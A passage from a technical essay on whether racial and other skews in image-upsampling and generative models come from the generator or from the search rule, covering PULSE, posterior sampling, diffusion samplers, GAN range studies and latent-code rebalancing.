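In the last of the three tests, Menon and colleagues examined the optimisation. They reasoned that if the latent space contained a wide range of people of colour and PULSE's search was missing them, enough random starts should find some. They tried this and report that it, too, "did not seem to have an effect".

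The reasoning depends on trying enough starts. If 2% of starts for a particular thumbnail end at a Black face, five starts would produce at least one such face only 10% of the time, and 100 starts would do so 87% of the time. Unless the number of starts is known, "no effect" sets no limit on the true rate.

It is also unclear what would have counted as an effect. The extra starts may have produced no people of colour at all, or a few in the same proportion as before. The second result would be expected, because independent restarts make a rare kind of face more likely to appear at least once but don't change the proportion of searches that end at each kind. In that case, Menon and colleagues could have seen about the same results as Klingemann and described them differently. If the extra starts produced none, the two reports conflict, and the most likely reason is that the search methods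 differed. Neither side published the counts that would settle this.

Searches from many starting points could also fail if the gradient leads away from a certain kind of face, even when the search starts near one. The restart test would then wrongly suggest that the optimisation was not the cause.

### The explanations that remain

Menon and colleagues found no effect in two tests and only modest differences in the third, so they attributed the bias to StyleGAN itself and the large share of its prior that leads to white faces. This explanation of PULSE's results depends on ruling out the alternatives, but the tests of the radius and of random starts were too poorly specified to do that.

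Even so, the low share of Black faces may not fully explain the results. If PULSE had returned random StyleGAN faces, about 27% of them would have been labelled something other than white. For photographs of people of colour, the thumbnail should have raised that proportion, because it contains some information about skin colour. If PULSE turned such people white in, for example, nine out of ten runs, something besides StyleGAN's overall shares must have contributed. The search might favour the majority, StyleGAN might lack faces of colour that match those thumbnails, or PULSE's approximation to the latent space might have reduced the share of faces of colour. But nobody reported how often PULSE turned people white, and the examples that spread on Twitter were chosen because they were striking.

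StyleGAN can draw Black and Indian faces, since it produced both in ordinary sampling. Failed searches are unlikely to explain most of the results, although they may explain the picture of Obama. StyleGAN may still be unable to draw some faces, such as those of older Black men or those in certain kinds of lighting. The search may also pass over suitable faces.

Testing the search on the model's own samples could have separated these last two possibilities. The researchers could have taken StyleGAN faces that people labelled Black, shrunk them to thumbnails, and run PULSE on each with a fixed number of random starts. Each thumbnail would then have at least one matching Black face that the generator can produce from an ordinary latent code. If PULSE still returned mostly white faces, the cause would be how it chooses among matching faces, not the generator's inability to produce a Black one.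 A later comparison with posterior sampling, which draws matching faces in proportion to their probability, examines that choice directly.

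## How the search rule itself can favour the majority

Many different faces can shrink to the same thumbnail, so a program that enlarges thumbnails needs a rule for choosing among them. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) showed that a seemingly reasonable rule can remove a minority from the results even when the generator can produce minority faces.

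Their example concerns cats and dogs. Suppose 80% of the animals are dogs, and a cat is never more than twice as likely as a dog to produce a given blurred picture. Before we look at the picture, the odds of a dog are 4 to 1. The picture can lower them no further than 2 to 1, so the probability of a dog is always at least 2/3. A program that returns the most likely species will return a dog every time.

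Posterior sampling avoids this by drawing at random from the posterior, the distribution of possible originals given the picture. If the probability of a cat is 1/3, it returns a cat a third of the time.

To compare the two rules, suppose there are 27 cats, 108 dogs and only two possible blurred pictures. Two thirds of the cats and one third of the dogs give the first picture, and the rest give the second. The probability that the animal is a cat is then 1/3 for the first picture and 1/9 for the second.

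| Rule | Cats returned as dogs | Dogs returned as cats | Cats among the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest species | 27 of 27 | 0 of 108 | 0% |
| Posterior sampling (on average) | 20 of 27 | 20 of 108 | 20% |

Posterior sampling makes 40 mistakes and the other rule makes 27, so the other rule is better if the only aim is to minimise mistakes. But posterior sampling keeps the share of cats at 20%, and it turns as many dogs into cats as cats into dogs. This balance holds for any mix of animals and any kind of blur because, given the picture, the true animal and the output are two independent draws from the same distribution. A true cat with a dog output is therefore exactly as likely as a true dog with a cat output.

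### Gradient steps with added noise

Nobody can list every face that matches a thumbnail, so programs approximate posterior sampling. Jalal and colleagues used Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each gradient step. For a latent code z and a thumbnail y, the update is

z ← z + η·∇ log p(z|y) + √(2η)·ξ,

where η is the step size and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. With a Gaussian prior, the log posterior is

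log p(z|y) = −‖z‖²/2 − ‖DS(G(z)) − y‖²/(2σ²) + constant,

where DS shrinks the image and σ is the assumed error in the thumbnail.

Without the noise, this is ordinary gradient ascent, which stops at a local peak. The noise keeps the code moving. If the steps are small and the run is long enough, the time the code spends in each region becomes proportional to that region's posterior probability. The noise matters even when the steps are tiny. With η = 0.0001, it changes each latent number by about 0.014 per step.

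The noise also keeps codes at a typical length by offsetting the inward pull of the term −‖z‖²/2. In each step, this pull lowers the variance of each latent number by about 2η times its current value, while the noise adds 2η. The two effects cancel when the variance is 1, the same as in the prior.

The method's weakness is that it is slow to move between separate groups of images. A run that starts among dogs may have to pass through codes that fit the thumbnail badly before it reaches any cats. If runs stop too early to make that crossing, the share of cats depends on where the runs started. A common remedy is to start with a heavily smoothed version of the distribution, in which the groups overlap, and gradually reduce the smoothing.

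### Whether PULSE picks the likeliest answer

Jalal and colleagues attribute "majority bias" to both PULSE and maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, which returns the single most probable answer. But the calculation about dogs does not apply directly to PULSE.

The most probable image need not belong to the most probable species. Suppose dogs have 2/3 of the posterior, spread over a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, while cats have 1/3, concentrated in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25. The peak density is 0.27 for dogs and 0.53 for cats, so MAP estimation returns a cat. PULSE keeps its codes on a sphere, where the prior density is the same for every code. Its result therefore depends on which matching image the gradient steps reach, and experiments are needed to tell whether this favours the majority.

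### The experiment with cats and dogs

Jalal and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 models on mixtures of cat and dog pictures, with either 20% or 80% cats. They compared PULSE with posterior sampling on 8×8-pixel pictures, with cats and dogs in the same proportions as in training. The last column below assumes that every wrong output showed the other species.

| Training data | Method | Cats wrong | Dogs wrong | Minority share of outputs |
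|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cats | PULSE | 101 of 125 | 10 of 500 | 5.4% |
| 20% cats | Posterior sampling | 70 of 125 | 59 of 500 | 18.2% |
| 80% cats | PULSE | 1 of 500 | 123 of 125 | 0.5% |
| 80% cats | Posterior sampling | 71 of 500 | 94 of 125 | 16.3% |

PULSE nearly eliminated whichever species was rarer. It reconstructed dogs almost perfectly when they were the majority and almost never when they were the minority, so the problem was not that dogs are hard to reconstruct.

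Posterior sampling came close to the balance theory predicts. With 20% cats, the numbers of errors were 70 and 59, a difference that chance easily explains. With 80% cats, they were 71 and 94, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in fourteen. As in the calculation, posterior sampling made more errors in total, 129 against 111 with 20% cats and 165 against 124 with 80%.

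The dog results in the last two rows are the most relevant to capability. With models trained on 80% cats, PULSE returned about three dogs in 625 attempts, while posterior sampling returned about 102. If both methods searched the same trained network, the network could produce recognisable dogs but PULSE rarely found them. The comparison is strictest if both methods also adjusted the same latent vectors. PULSE normally adjusts a separate vector for each layer, so a sampler that adjusts only z would search a somewhat different set of images.

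Jalal and colleagues also compared the methods on human faces, but PULSE searched a StyleGAN, while posterior sampling used NCSNv2, a close relative of diffusion models. Either the generator or the search rule could therefore explain the difference in results. The experiment with animals shows that a search like PULSE's can favour the majority, so the same explanation is plausible for the white faces PULSE produced in 2020. The experiment does not show how much of that skew came from the search.

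### Fairness without a fixed list of groups

Jalal and colleagues wanted a definition of fairness that would not depend on anyone's list of races. They considered three criteria, in which X is the true image, X̂ the reconstruction and C a group:

- Representation demographic parity requires P(X̂ ∈ C | X ∈ C) to be the same for every group, so that everyone has the same chance of a reconstruction in their own group.
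- Proportional representation requires P(X̂ ∈ C) = P(X ∈ C), so that each group has the same share of the outputs as of the originals.
- Conditional proportional representation requires P(X̂ ∈ C | y) = P(X ∈ C | y) for every thumbnail y, so that the outputs for each thumbnail follow the evidence.

The first criterion depends heavily on how we draw the groups. Suppose a program returns white people as white 60% of the time. It returns South Asian people as South Asian 40% of the time and as East Asian 20% of the time, and East Asian people as East Asian 40% of the time and as South Asian 20% of the time. If "Asian" is one group, its success rate is also 60%, and the program satisfies parity. If we split the group, each Asian group's rate is 40% while the rate for white people is still 60%, and the program fails. Jalal and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee this kind of parity without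 knowing the groups in advance.

Posterior sampling is provably the only method that achieves conditional proportional representation for all groupings at once. If a method's outputs for a thumbnail fall in every possible set of images with the same probability as the posterior assigns to that set, they have the same distribution as the posterior. Conversely, an exact posterior sampler satisfies the condition for any set, including groups that nobody has named.

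This guarantee does not give members of a minority the same chance of a correct result as members of the majority. When two groups have equal numbers of errors, the smaller group has the higher error rate. In the experiment with 20% cats, posterior sampling got 56% of cats and 12% of dogs wrong.

The guarantee also assumes that the program uses the true distribution of originals, whereas a real program uses the distribution its generator learned. If training shrank a group's latent volume from 4% to 1%, an exact sampler would reproduce the smaller share whenever the thumbnail was uninformative. A sampler can therefore remove the skew caused by the search but not the skew in the generator.

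### Reconstructions in the right group but of poor quality

None of these criteria measures quality directly. Ohayon, Elad and Michaeli (2024), in *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration*, describe a program that returns varied, realistic cats for blurred cats but the same picture of a dog for every blurred dog. If the blur never hides the species, the program satisfies all three criteria for the groups "cats" and "dogs", although it is useless for restoring pictures of dogs. It would fail conditional proportional representation for finer groups, such as dogs that look like the one in that picture and dogs that do not, but in practice a test uses only a few groups.

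Ohayon and colleagues compare the whole distribution of a group's real images with the distribution of its reconstructions. They call the distance between these distributions the group perceptual index, and consider a method fair if every group has the same index. They prove that when the blurred images of two groups overlap more than the originals did, the index cannot be zero for both groups.

Posterior sampling can fail this test too. An exact sampler reproduces the overall distribution of images, so with only two groups, any excess of images in one group's reconstructions must match a shortfall in the other's. Their results imply that the total variation distance between a group's reconstructions and its real images, multiplied by the group's share of the population, is the same for both groups. With 20% cats and 80% dogs, the reconstructions of cats are four times as far from real cats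 as those of dogs are from real dogs.

One study tested 11 restoration programs, including several based on diffusion models, on faces in four groups. An editing model turned celebrity photographs into young and old versions of Asian and non-Asian people, and a photograph was used only if a classifier accepted all four versions. Young non-Asian faces fared best overall. Old Asian and old non-Asian faces were restored to the correct group about equally often, but in most tests the reconstructions of old Asian faces had a worse index than those of old non-Asian faces. At the most severe blur, almost no old faces were restored to the correct group, so the share of correct restorations could not reveal the difference. The test faces were synthetic, so some of the gap may exist because the editing model made better faces for some groups than for others.

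### Face models retrained on skewed and balanced data

In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024), Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues retrained five methods on two sets of photographs. FairFace has about 87,000 photographs spread nearly evenly over seven racial categories. UnfairFace is a subset of about 20,000, more than 80% of which show white people. They then reduced 200 faces from each category to 16 by 16 pixels, enlarged them to 128 by 128, and used a classifier to check whether the racial category had changed.

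| Method | Category changed, trained on UnfairFace | Category changed, trained on FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| pSp (an encoder predicts the latent code) | 56% | 37% |
| fair-pSp (pSp with fairness training) | 46% | 30% |
| Posterior sampling | 33% | 31% |
| DDRM (a diffusion method) | 68% | 36% |

Posterior sampling was the least affected by the skewed data, though its images tended to be blurry. These figures do not isolate the effect of the search rule, because PULSE and the encoders used StyleGAN models while the other two methods used other kinds of generator. UnfairFace also has less than a quarter as many photographs as FairFace, so some of the extra errors may come from having less data.

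Another test used thumbnails that contained almost no information about race. The researchers averaged all the test faces in each category, shrank each average to 4 by 4 pixels, and enlarged it 100 times. When trained on UnfairFace, PULSE produced white faces about 97% of the time, compared with about 94% for DDRM and 71% for posterior sampling.

Laszkiewicz and colleagues count any departure from equal shares as unfair, and no method passed their statistical tests. Conditional proportional representation, with UnfairFace as the reference, instead requires a white face more than 80% of the time when a thumbnail contains no information about race. By that standard, PULSE and DDRM probably returned too many white faces, while posterior sampling returned too few. However, the thumbnails may have contained some information about race, because an average face still has its group's average skin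 tone.

PULSE remained heavily skewed after training on balanced data. It produced no white faces from these thumbnails, and nearly all its results fell into the Southeast Asian and Latino categories. Since no category was a majority in the training data, "majority bias" cannot explain this. The search may drift towards faces that resemble a blurred average, or these categories may occupy too much volume in the StyleGAN's latent space. Measuring each category's share of the StyleGAN's ordinary samples would help to distinguish these explanations.

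### Diffusion methods that only approximate the posterior

DDRM is meant to sample from the posterior, yet it changed the most faces when trained on skewed data. A method designed for posterior sampling may therefore not do it in practice. Later research has found similar problems in Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS), which many restoration programs build on.

At each step, a diffusion sampler has a noisy image x_t that could lead to many clean images x₀. To take account of the thumbnail y, it should average the fit over all of them, but this is too slow. DPS measures the fit of their average instead:

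E[p(y|x₀) | x_t] ≈ p(y | E[x₀|x_t]).

This can change the balance between groups. For example, if +1 represents a dog, −1 represents a cat, and 80% of the animals are dogs, then 80% of the results should still be dogs after a measurement of 0, because it fits both equally well. But the average possible original is 0.6 at the start, and DPS pushes it towards 0, which is closer to cats. Here the error favours the minority, but with other measurements or settings it could favour the majority.

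*When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (Burns and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) finds that approximations of this family can give the wrong weight to different kinds of answer, even when the measurement is as simple as shrinking an image. Some of them settle too early on one cluster of images and can return images from clusters that do not fit the measurement. *Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling* (Porteous, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) shows that DPS is biased even when the network's estimates are exact, and derives a formula for which parts of the posterior it samples too often or too rarely.

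In practice, DPS may behave more like a search for one good answer. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, used it to enlarge photographs eightfold and found that its outputs varied much less than those of a model trained for the task. It gave good pictures only when it was strongly constrained to match the small input image. At that setting, the gradient it followed averaged 5.86 at the first step, although the average should be zero for a true posterior. They conclude that DPS is closer to maximising the posterior than to sampling from it. *Unbiased Diffusion Variational Inversion via Principled Posterior Matching* (2026) reports that DPS and two other methods each produced nearly identical outputs when part of a face was hidden. A method that always gives the same answer to an ambiguous picture cannot return each group as often as the evidence warrants.

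Measures of accuracy can fail to show that a method favours the majority. *Beyond Accuracy* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested diffusion methods on an artificial problem whose exact posterior had a stronger and a weaker cluster, and some methods missed the weaker one. One method, RED-Diff, had an average error of 1.11, about the same as the 1.13 of true posterior samples, but its measured distance from the posterior was 1.57, compared with 0.35 for the true samples.

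That measure is also limited because it uses only the gradient of the log posterior. As with diffusion training, the relative size of two well-separated groups barely affects this gradient. A method could therefore score well while returning the rarer group far less often than it should, so it is still necessary to count the outputs in each group.

None of these studies of DPS and related methods measured errors by race, so they show how a restoration program could favour a majority but not how often current ones do. *PosteriorBench* (2026) finds that the outputs of current methods still differ from the correct posterior, but its test problems come from physics.

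### Changes of race in current portrait editors

More recent figures by race come from a different task, editing portraits according to written instructions. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) measured how often three models changed the person's apparent race.

| Group in the portrait | Qwen | Step1X | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6.7% | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| East Asian | 5.4% | 1.7% | 9.6% |
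| Indian | 8.8% | 14.2% | 18.5% |
| Latino | 14.2% | 11.7% | 15.1% |
| Middle Eastern | 12.1% | 10.0% | 17.9% |
| Southeast Asian | 15.8% | 3.8% | 15.1% |
| White | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

All three editing models changed white people least often. They receive a full portrait, while PULSE received only a thumbnail, so missing detail in the input is a less likely cause here. For FLUX, prompts that described the person's features reduced the changes, most for Black people and hardly at all for white people. The same network could therefore have avoided at least some of the changes.

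The pattern varies with the kind of error. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found that most models carried out most types of edit with little or no bias by gender or skin tone. But on unrequested changes, dark-skinned men fared worst in every model.

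## Evidence that some outputs are beyond the model

A search that favours the majority can miss images that a generator makes easily, but the generator may be unable to make some other images at all, and no better search would find those. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for such cases in GANs trained on photographs of bedrooms and churches. Scenes suit this work because software can divide them into objects, and people disagree less about whether a picture contains a fence than about the race of the person in it.

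### Objects missing from generated scenes

Bau and colleagues ran 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images through a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to one of 336 kinds of object. They then compared the average area that each kind covered in the two sets. People, cars and fences covered less of the generated churches than of the real ones. Among the bedroom models, an older design called WGAN-GP gave too little area to beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN gave these about the right area but gave too little to doors, wardrobes and people.

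They also combined all the differences into one number, the Fréchet segmentation distance:

FSD = ‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_g Σ_t)^(1/2)).

Here μ_g and μ_t list the average areas in the generated and training images, and Σ_g and Σ_t are the covariances of those areas.

| Images compared with real bedrooms | Distance |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
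| A second sample of real bedrooms | 5.57 |

The last row shows how much of the distance comes from chance. WGAN-GP's squared distance from the real bedrooms is about 19 times StyleGAN's, so it is about 4.4 times as far away. All three GANs were trained on the same photographs, so the data alone cannot explain the differences between them.

These figures show that some objects are underrepresented, not that they are absent. Because the method measures area, a shortage could mean either fewer objects or smaller ones. If people cover half as much of the generated images as of the real ones, the generator may draw half as many people, or the same number at 71% of the height.

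### Reconstruction from the later layers

To find out whether the generator could produce the missing objects, Bau and colleagues tried to reconstruct real photographs that contained them. Searching for a latent code did not work. With a 15-layer Progressive GAN, this kind of search could not recover even the generator's own images, so its failure on a photograph would have been weak evidence that the generator could not produce the image.

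They therefore split the generator into its early layers, which turn the code z into intermediate values r, and its later layers G_f, which turn r into an image. Whatever the whole generator can make, its later layers can make too, since every image passes through them:

range(G) ⊆ range(G_f).

If no values of r make the later layers draw a fence, then no code makes the whole generator draw one.

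The search for r starts from a guess. A separate network E, trained to run the generator backwards, estimates a code z₀ for the photograph x. The search then adds a small correction δᵢ to the output of each early layer and adjusts these corrections to minimise

ℓ(x, G_f(r)) + λ·Σ‖δᵢ‖²,

where ℓ measures how much the two images differ, both in their pixels and in the features that an image-recognition network extracts. The second term, with λ = 1, keeps r close to values that the early layers really produce.

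The reconstructions left out large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence entirely, rather than showing smeared people or broken fences. When the bedroom model reconstructed a dining room, the white tablecloth looked like a bed sheet. Rarity in the training data cannot fully explain the omissions, because the church model left out people more than fountains, even though people were more common in the church photographs.

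As a control, Bau and colleagues ran the same search on 100 of the generator's own images and recovered them with over 99% accuracy. They concluded that large differences between a photograph and its reconstruction were unlikely to be caused by the search.

### Whether the layer search proves inability

If no value of r makes the later layers produce an object, then the whole generator cannot produce it either. But the search examined only values near its starting guess. Producing a person might require larger corrections than the penalty allows, and the search would then leave the person out even though the later layers could produce one.

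The control does not fully resolve this objection. Network E learned from generated images, so its initial estimates are close to the true values when the target is another generated image. At the fourth layer, the correlation between them was already 95.5%. For a real photograph, the initial estimate may be much further off. The search could also fail on people without lowering the average accuracy much. Suppose two of the 100 images contained a large human figure, the search reproduced neither figure, and the correlation for those images fell to 0.90. If the other 98 scored 0.995, the average would still be 0.993.

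Without the penalty, the search could find images that the complete generator cannot produce. Abdal and colleagues' unrestricted search made a face generator reproduce cats, and an unrestricted search of the church model might likewise produce people from values that the early layers never supply. *GAN Inversion for Out-of-Range Images with Geometric Transformations* (2021) shows this happening in StyleGAN, which was trained on aligned faces. Ordinary inversion fails on shifted or rotated faces, but a wider search that also adjusts features inside the network reproduces them. Part of the network can therefore produce a shifted face although the complete generator apparently cannot. For the same reason, Bau and colleagues recommend their own method only for finding omissions, not for demonstrating abilities.

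The penalty makes the experiment weaker proof about the generator's range but more relevant to its capability, because the search tests whether the object appears near values the generator uses. The omissions, together with the shortage of large human figures in ordinary samples, make it likely that such figures were outside the church model's capability. A more direct control would be to collect any generated churches that contain a large figure and check whether the search keeps the figure.

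Changes to training provide separate evidence. In *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) sorted the training images into 100 clusters during training and required the generator to imitate each cluster. One of their tests used pictures of three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 combinations. An ordinary GAN produced only 133 of these on average, while theirs produced all 1,000. The combinations were roughly equally common, so rarity does not explain the ordinary GAN's omissions.

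The improvement was smaller for 1.8 million photographs of places. The segmentation distance fell from 125.4 to 87.67, and the average error in reconstructing 50,000 training photographs fell from 0.528 to 0.433. Assigning the images to clusters at random reduced the distance to 112.4, so about a third of the reduction in distance did not depend on meaningful clusters. The reconstructions came from a search over latent codes, and that search may also have been easier in the new model. Even so, both gains suggest that the ordinary GAN's omissions were partly a failure of training.

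### How far an edit can go

A generator may also be able to vary an object, but only up to a point. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, studied such limits in BigGAN, which draws 1,000 categories of object. For each type of edit, such as zooming, they found a single direction w in the latent space that minimised the average of

ℓ(G(z + αw), edit(G(z), α)),

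where α is the size of the edit and edit(·) is an ordinary image operation, such as cropping and enlarging.

As α increased, the pictures eventually stopped changing or became unrealistic. A Persian cat grew only to a certain size, and a pizza did not rotate. The same direction turned red sports cars blue but left fire engines red.

Jahanian and colleagues suspected that the training photographs set these limits. For 100 categories, they compared the variety in the photographs with how far an edit could move the average output. Robins appear at similar sizes in the photographs, and zooming changed the generated robins little, while laptops varied more in both respects. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.59 for straight paths through the latent space and from 0.49 to 0.60 for curved ones. Squared, these correlations imply that variety in the photographs accounts for 8% to 36% of the differences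 between categories, and that much of the variation has other causes.

A failed edit is weak evidence that the model can't produce the intended image. Each edit used the same direction for every category, so BigGAN might have a code for a blue fire engine in some other direction. Large values of α also move the code outside the typical region, where poor images are little evidence about capability. The correlations are also consistent with both explanations, because a category with little variety in training could have no codes for unusual versions or just very few.

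A further experiment by Jahanian and colleagues separates the two explanations better. They trained a simpler GAN on handwritten digits, with and without transformed copies of the digits in the training set, and used the same method to find editing directions in both models. Edits were more accurate in the model trained with the copies, and its digits kept their shape under large edits. Since the method was the same, the difference must come from training. On small colour photographs, however, none of their approaches produced realistic edits. Variety in the training data is also not a strict limit, because StyleGAN could turn faces green although its training data contained no naturally green faces.

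### Less variety or lower quality within a group

Limits of this kind may differ between groups of people. Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues (2022), in *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)*, developed a method that starts from a StyleGAN2 face and changes some features, such as the hair, while keeping others, such as identity, nearly constant. For a small step δ in the latent space, it looks for a large value of the ratio

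(δᵀA_c δ) / (δᵀA_f δ),

where A_c describes how strongly each step alters the features that should change, and A_f does the same for those that should stay fixed. They observed that light-skinned starting faces gave more diverse series of images than dark-skinned ones.

If this is right, choosing latent codes to produce more dark-skinned faces would not remove the whole disparity, because those faces would still be less varied. But Balakrishnan and colleagues give no measurements of the difference. They also point out that face-recognition networks, one of which they used to hold identity constant, have ethnic biases. Such a bias could block harmless edits if the network reacts too strongly to changes of lighting on dark skin, or permit too many if it fails to distinguish different dark-skinned people. Measuring the variety among ordinary samples from each group would avoid this problem.

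The evidence on quality is also thin. Maluleke and colleagues say in their introduction that the quality of Black faces stayed constant whatever the racial mix of the training data, but their results section says that the quality of each group's faces rose with its share of the training data. When they ranked Black faces from three generators, the one trained mostly on white faces supplied 17% of the top 50 after adjustment for the number of Black faces it made, which corresponds to only about three images. If quality did not depend on the mix, we would expect about seven, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about one time in twelve. The generators' scores on a standard automatic measure of overall quality barely differed, ranging from 5.60 to 5.68.

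### A model trained without paintings

Researchers can also deliberately build a model that lacks an ability. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a text-to-image model on about 9 million photographs after filtering out paintings, drawings and similar images. They checked manually and found some kind of art, mostly sculptures and logos, in about 0.7% of the remaining pictures.

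StyleAligned transfers an artist's style to new images without retraining the model. Its results scored 0.47 for similarity to the artist's paintings on Stable Diffusion, which had seen a great deal of art, and 0.22 on the model trained without paintings. This is similar to testing a search on a B-free generator, although the two models also differed in other ways, since Stable Diffusion had learned from about 600 million images and used a different text encoder. A score of 0.22 also does not mean the style was completely absent, because Stable Diffusion scored the same when given only the artist's name.

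Ren and colleagues next adjusted the photograph model's weights using between 9 and 50 paintings by each artist. Its score rose to 0.34, and 76.2% of raters preferred its style to that of Stable Diffusion prompted with the artist's name. Because this method changes the weights, the original ones could still have been incapable of producing these styles. But the experiment shows that a little training may be enough to supply a missing ability.

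### Current text-to-image models

The argument from later layers does not transfer easily to diffusion models. Jiang and Haghtalab proved that almost every diffusion network that adds no fresh noise during sampling has a code for every possible output, so no object is outside its range. We therefore have to ask whether typical noise and a reasonable prompt can produce the object. Diffusion models are also less likely than GANs to omit common objects entirely, because every training image enters the diffusion loss directly.

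Diffusion models still leave out some visual concepts. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) gave the captions of 10,000 real images to four models and compared the results with the originals, using a network that breaks each picture down into 32,000 visual concepts. Concepts such as bird feeders and DVD discs appeared much less often or less strongly in the generated images than in the real ones. All four models failed to reproduce the plain white background of documents, while only Kandinsky failed on pans. Concepts that were rare in the real images tended to show larger discrepancies.

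Bohacek and colleagues title one section "Generative Image Models Cannot Produce Unseen Concepts", but they only sampled images and did not search for noise or prompts more likely to produce the missing concepts. There were more concepts than images, so many concepts may have had only a few chances to appear. If ten captions include a bird feeder and none of the resulting images contains one, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

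Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025), in *CARINOX*, searched for better initial noise, using gradient steps from five random starts with the model frozen. For one model, SD-Turbo, human ratings of how well the images matched the prompts rose from 0.46 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ratings reached only 0.62 for complex prompts and 0.65 for prompts about depth, such as one object in front of another. The gains levelled off after about 50 steps and five starts.

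That plateau could hide rare successes, so it may not be the limit of the model's ability. If 1% of starts lead to a correct image, going from five starts to ten raises the chance of finding one from 4.9% to only 9.6%, which would hardly affect an average over many prompts. The scorers that guided the search may also have failed to recognise correct images. A search can also fail because its goals are badly weighted. Harrington and colleagues found that a surfboard missing from the first image stayed missing when their search used a measure of visual difference to make the images more varied. They suggest that giving more weight to image quality and to the prompt might bring it back.

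Other researchers blame the model for failures that remain after they improve the inputs. *VisualPrompter* (2025), which rewrites prompts automatically, attributes most of its remaining errors to the generator's difficulty with several objects at once. *Diff-Aid* (2026) adjusts how the prompt influences two newer models, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, but still gets poor results for the yarrow flower, which it attributes to the frozen network. *ADAPT* (2026) notes that existing methods struggle with extremely rare combinations, such as a smiling raccoon with horns, a beard and spots, although earlier researchers had recovered some rare concepts by choosing the starting noise. These explanations are plausible, but other methods might still produce the outputs that these methods could not.

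Counting errors are better evidence that image models are unreliable than that they are unable to count. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (2025) tested four commercial models, which drew the right number of objects between 34% and 58% of the time. Rewriting the prompts in four different ways lowered each model's average accuracy. The accuracy of the best model, Imagen-3, fell from 58% with the original prompts to 34% with the rewritten ones. Despite the paper's title, Imagen-3 can evidently draw the correct number in many cases, since it was right more than half the time with the original prompts.

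More recent commercial models also fail at things that they can almost certainly draw. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, found that GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image often include objects that the prompt excludes, such as the lamp in "a desk without a lamp". Asking for a desk without mentioning lamps would test whether the model can draw one without a lamp. For most groups of people, no such simple rewording is available, and none of these studies of text-to-image models tested whether a group stays missing after a search. Outside researchers cannot run a gradient search on the commercial models because it requires access to the weights.

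## Evidence that face generators can produce more than they sample

Anyone with access to a generator's weights can run a simpler test than a gradient search by keeping the network fixed and changing only which latent codes go into it. If a rare group then makes up an equal share of the images, and its images are as good and as varied as those of other groups, the model could already generate that group well but rarely did so under ordinary sampling.

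The most direct way to change the codes is rejection sampling, drawing codes as usual and keeping only those that give the wanted groups. *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (2026) balances gender and age this way, using simple predictors that estimate both from the code. Every code kept is an ordinary draw, so it is certainly typical, but a group with 2% of the latent volume needs about 50 draws per image.

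If the labels are correct, rejection sampling will equalise the counts of any groups that occupy some volume of the latent space. Equal counts alone are therefore little better as evidence of capability than one good face from each group among the ordinary samples. Rejection sampling also leaves the quality within each group unchanged, so the evidence about capability has to come from comparing quality and variety between groups.

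*Pick, Don't Push* (2026) applies the same idea to emotion in generated faces. It chooses among candidate noise vectors instead of retraining the generator, so each chosen image is still a sample of the frozen model under Gaussian noise. This limits the method's ability to find rare outputs. With 100 candidates per image, a kind of output with a probability of one in a million would appear among the candidates for only about one image in 10,000.

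### Shifting StyleGAN2's codes

Tan, Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining*, balanced the faces from a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ. They first measured how uneven the faces were. For K groups with shares p₁ to p_K, their measure is

Σ p_k·log(K·p_k),

which is zero when all the shares are equal. With two groups and natural logarithms, it reaches its maximum of 0.693 when one group is missing. The percentages below are the shares of the rarer category that the figures imply if the logarithms are natural.

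| Attribute | FFHQ photographs | Ordinary samples | Rebalanced samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or not | 0.576 (2.5%) | 0.603 (1.8%) | 0.0003 (48.7%) |
| Asian or not | 0.279 (14.5%) | 0.319 (12.4%) | 0.000005 (49.8%) |
| Glasses or none | 0.191 (20%) | 0.246 (16.5%) | 0.0006 (48.3%) |
| Young or old | 0.034 (37%) | 0.059 (33%) | 0.00001 (49.8%) |

Each attribute was more uneven in the ordinary samples than in the photographs, so Tan and colleagues conclude that the GAN amplifies the imbalance in its training data. Maluleke and colleagues found no such change, but with 1,000 faces they could not have detected a drop as small as the one for Black faces. The amplification might also be a measurement error, if the classifiers make different mistakes on real and generated faces.

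The rebalancing works as follows:

1. Generate 50,000 faces from random codes and score each one with the classifiers.
2. For each attribute, take the faces with the highest 2% and lowest 2% of scores. Find the flat boundary in W that best separates their codes, and the unit vector n perpendicular to it.
3. For each group, draw 2,500 new codes and move each one to a fixed distance α from the boundary, on the wanted side: w′ = w − (n·w)n + αn, where α is 3 or −3.
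4. Discard any code whose face the classifier puts in the wrong group.
5. Fit a Gaussian mixture, a sum of ten bell-shaped clusters, to the codes that remain.
6. Sample the same number of codes from each group's mixture.

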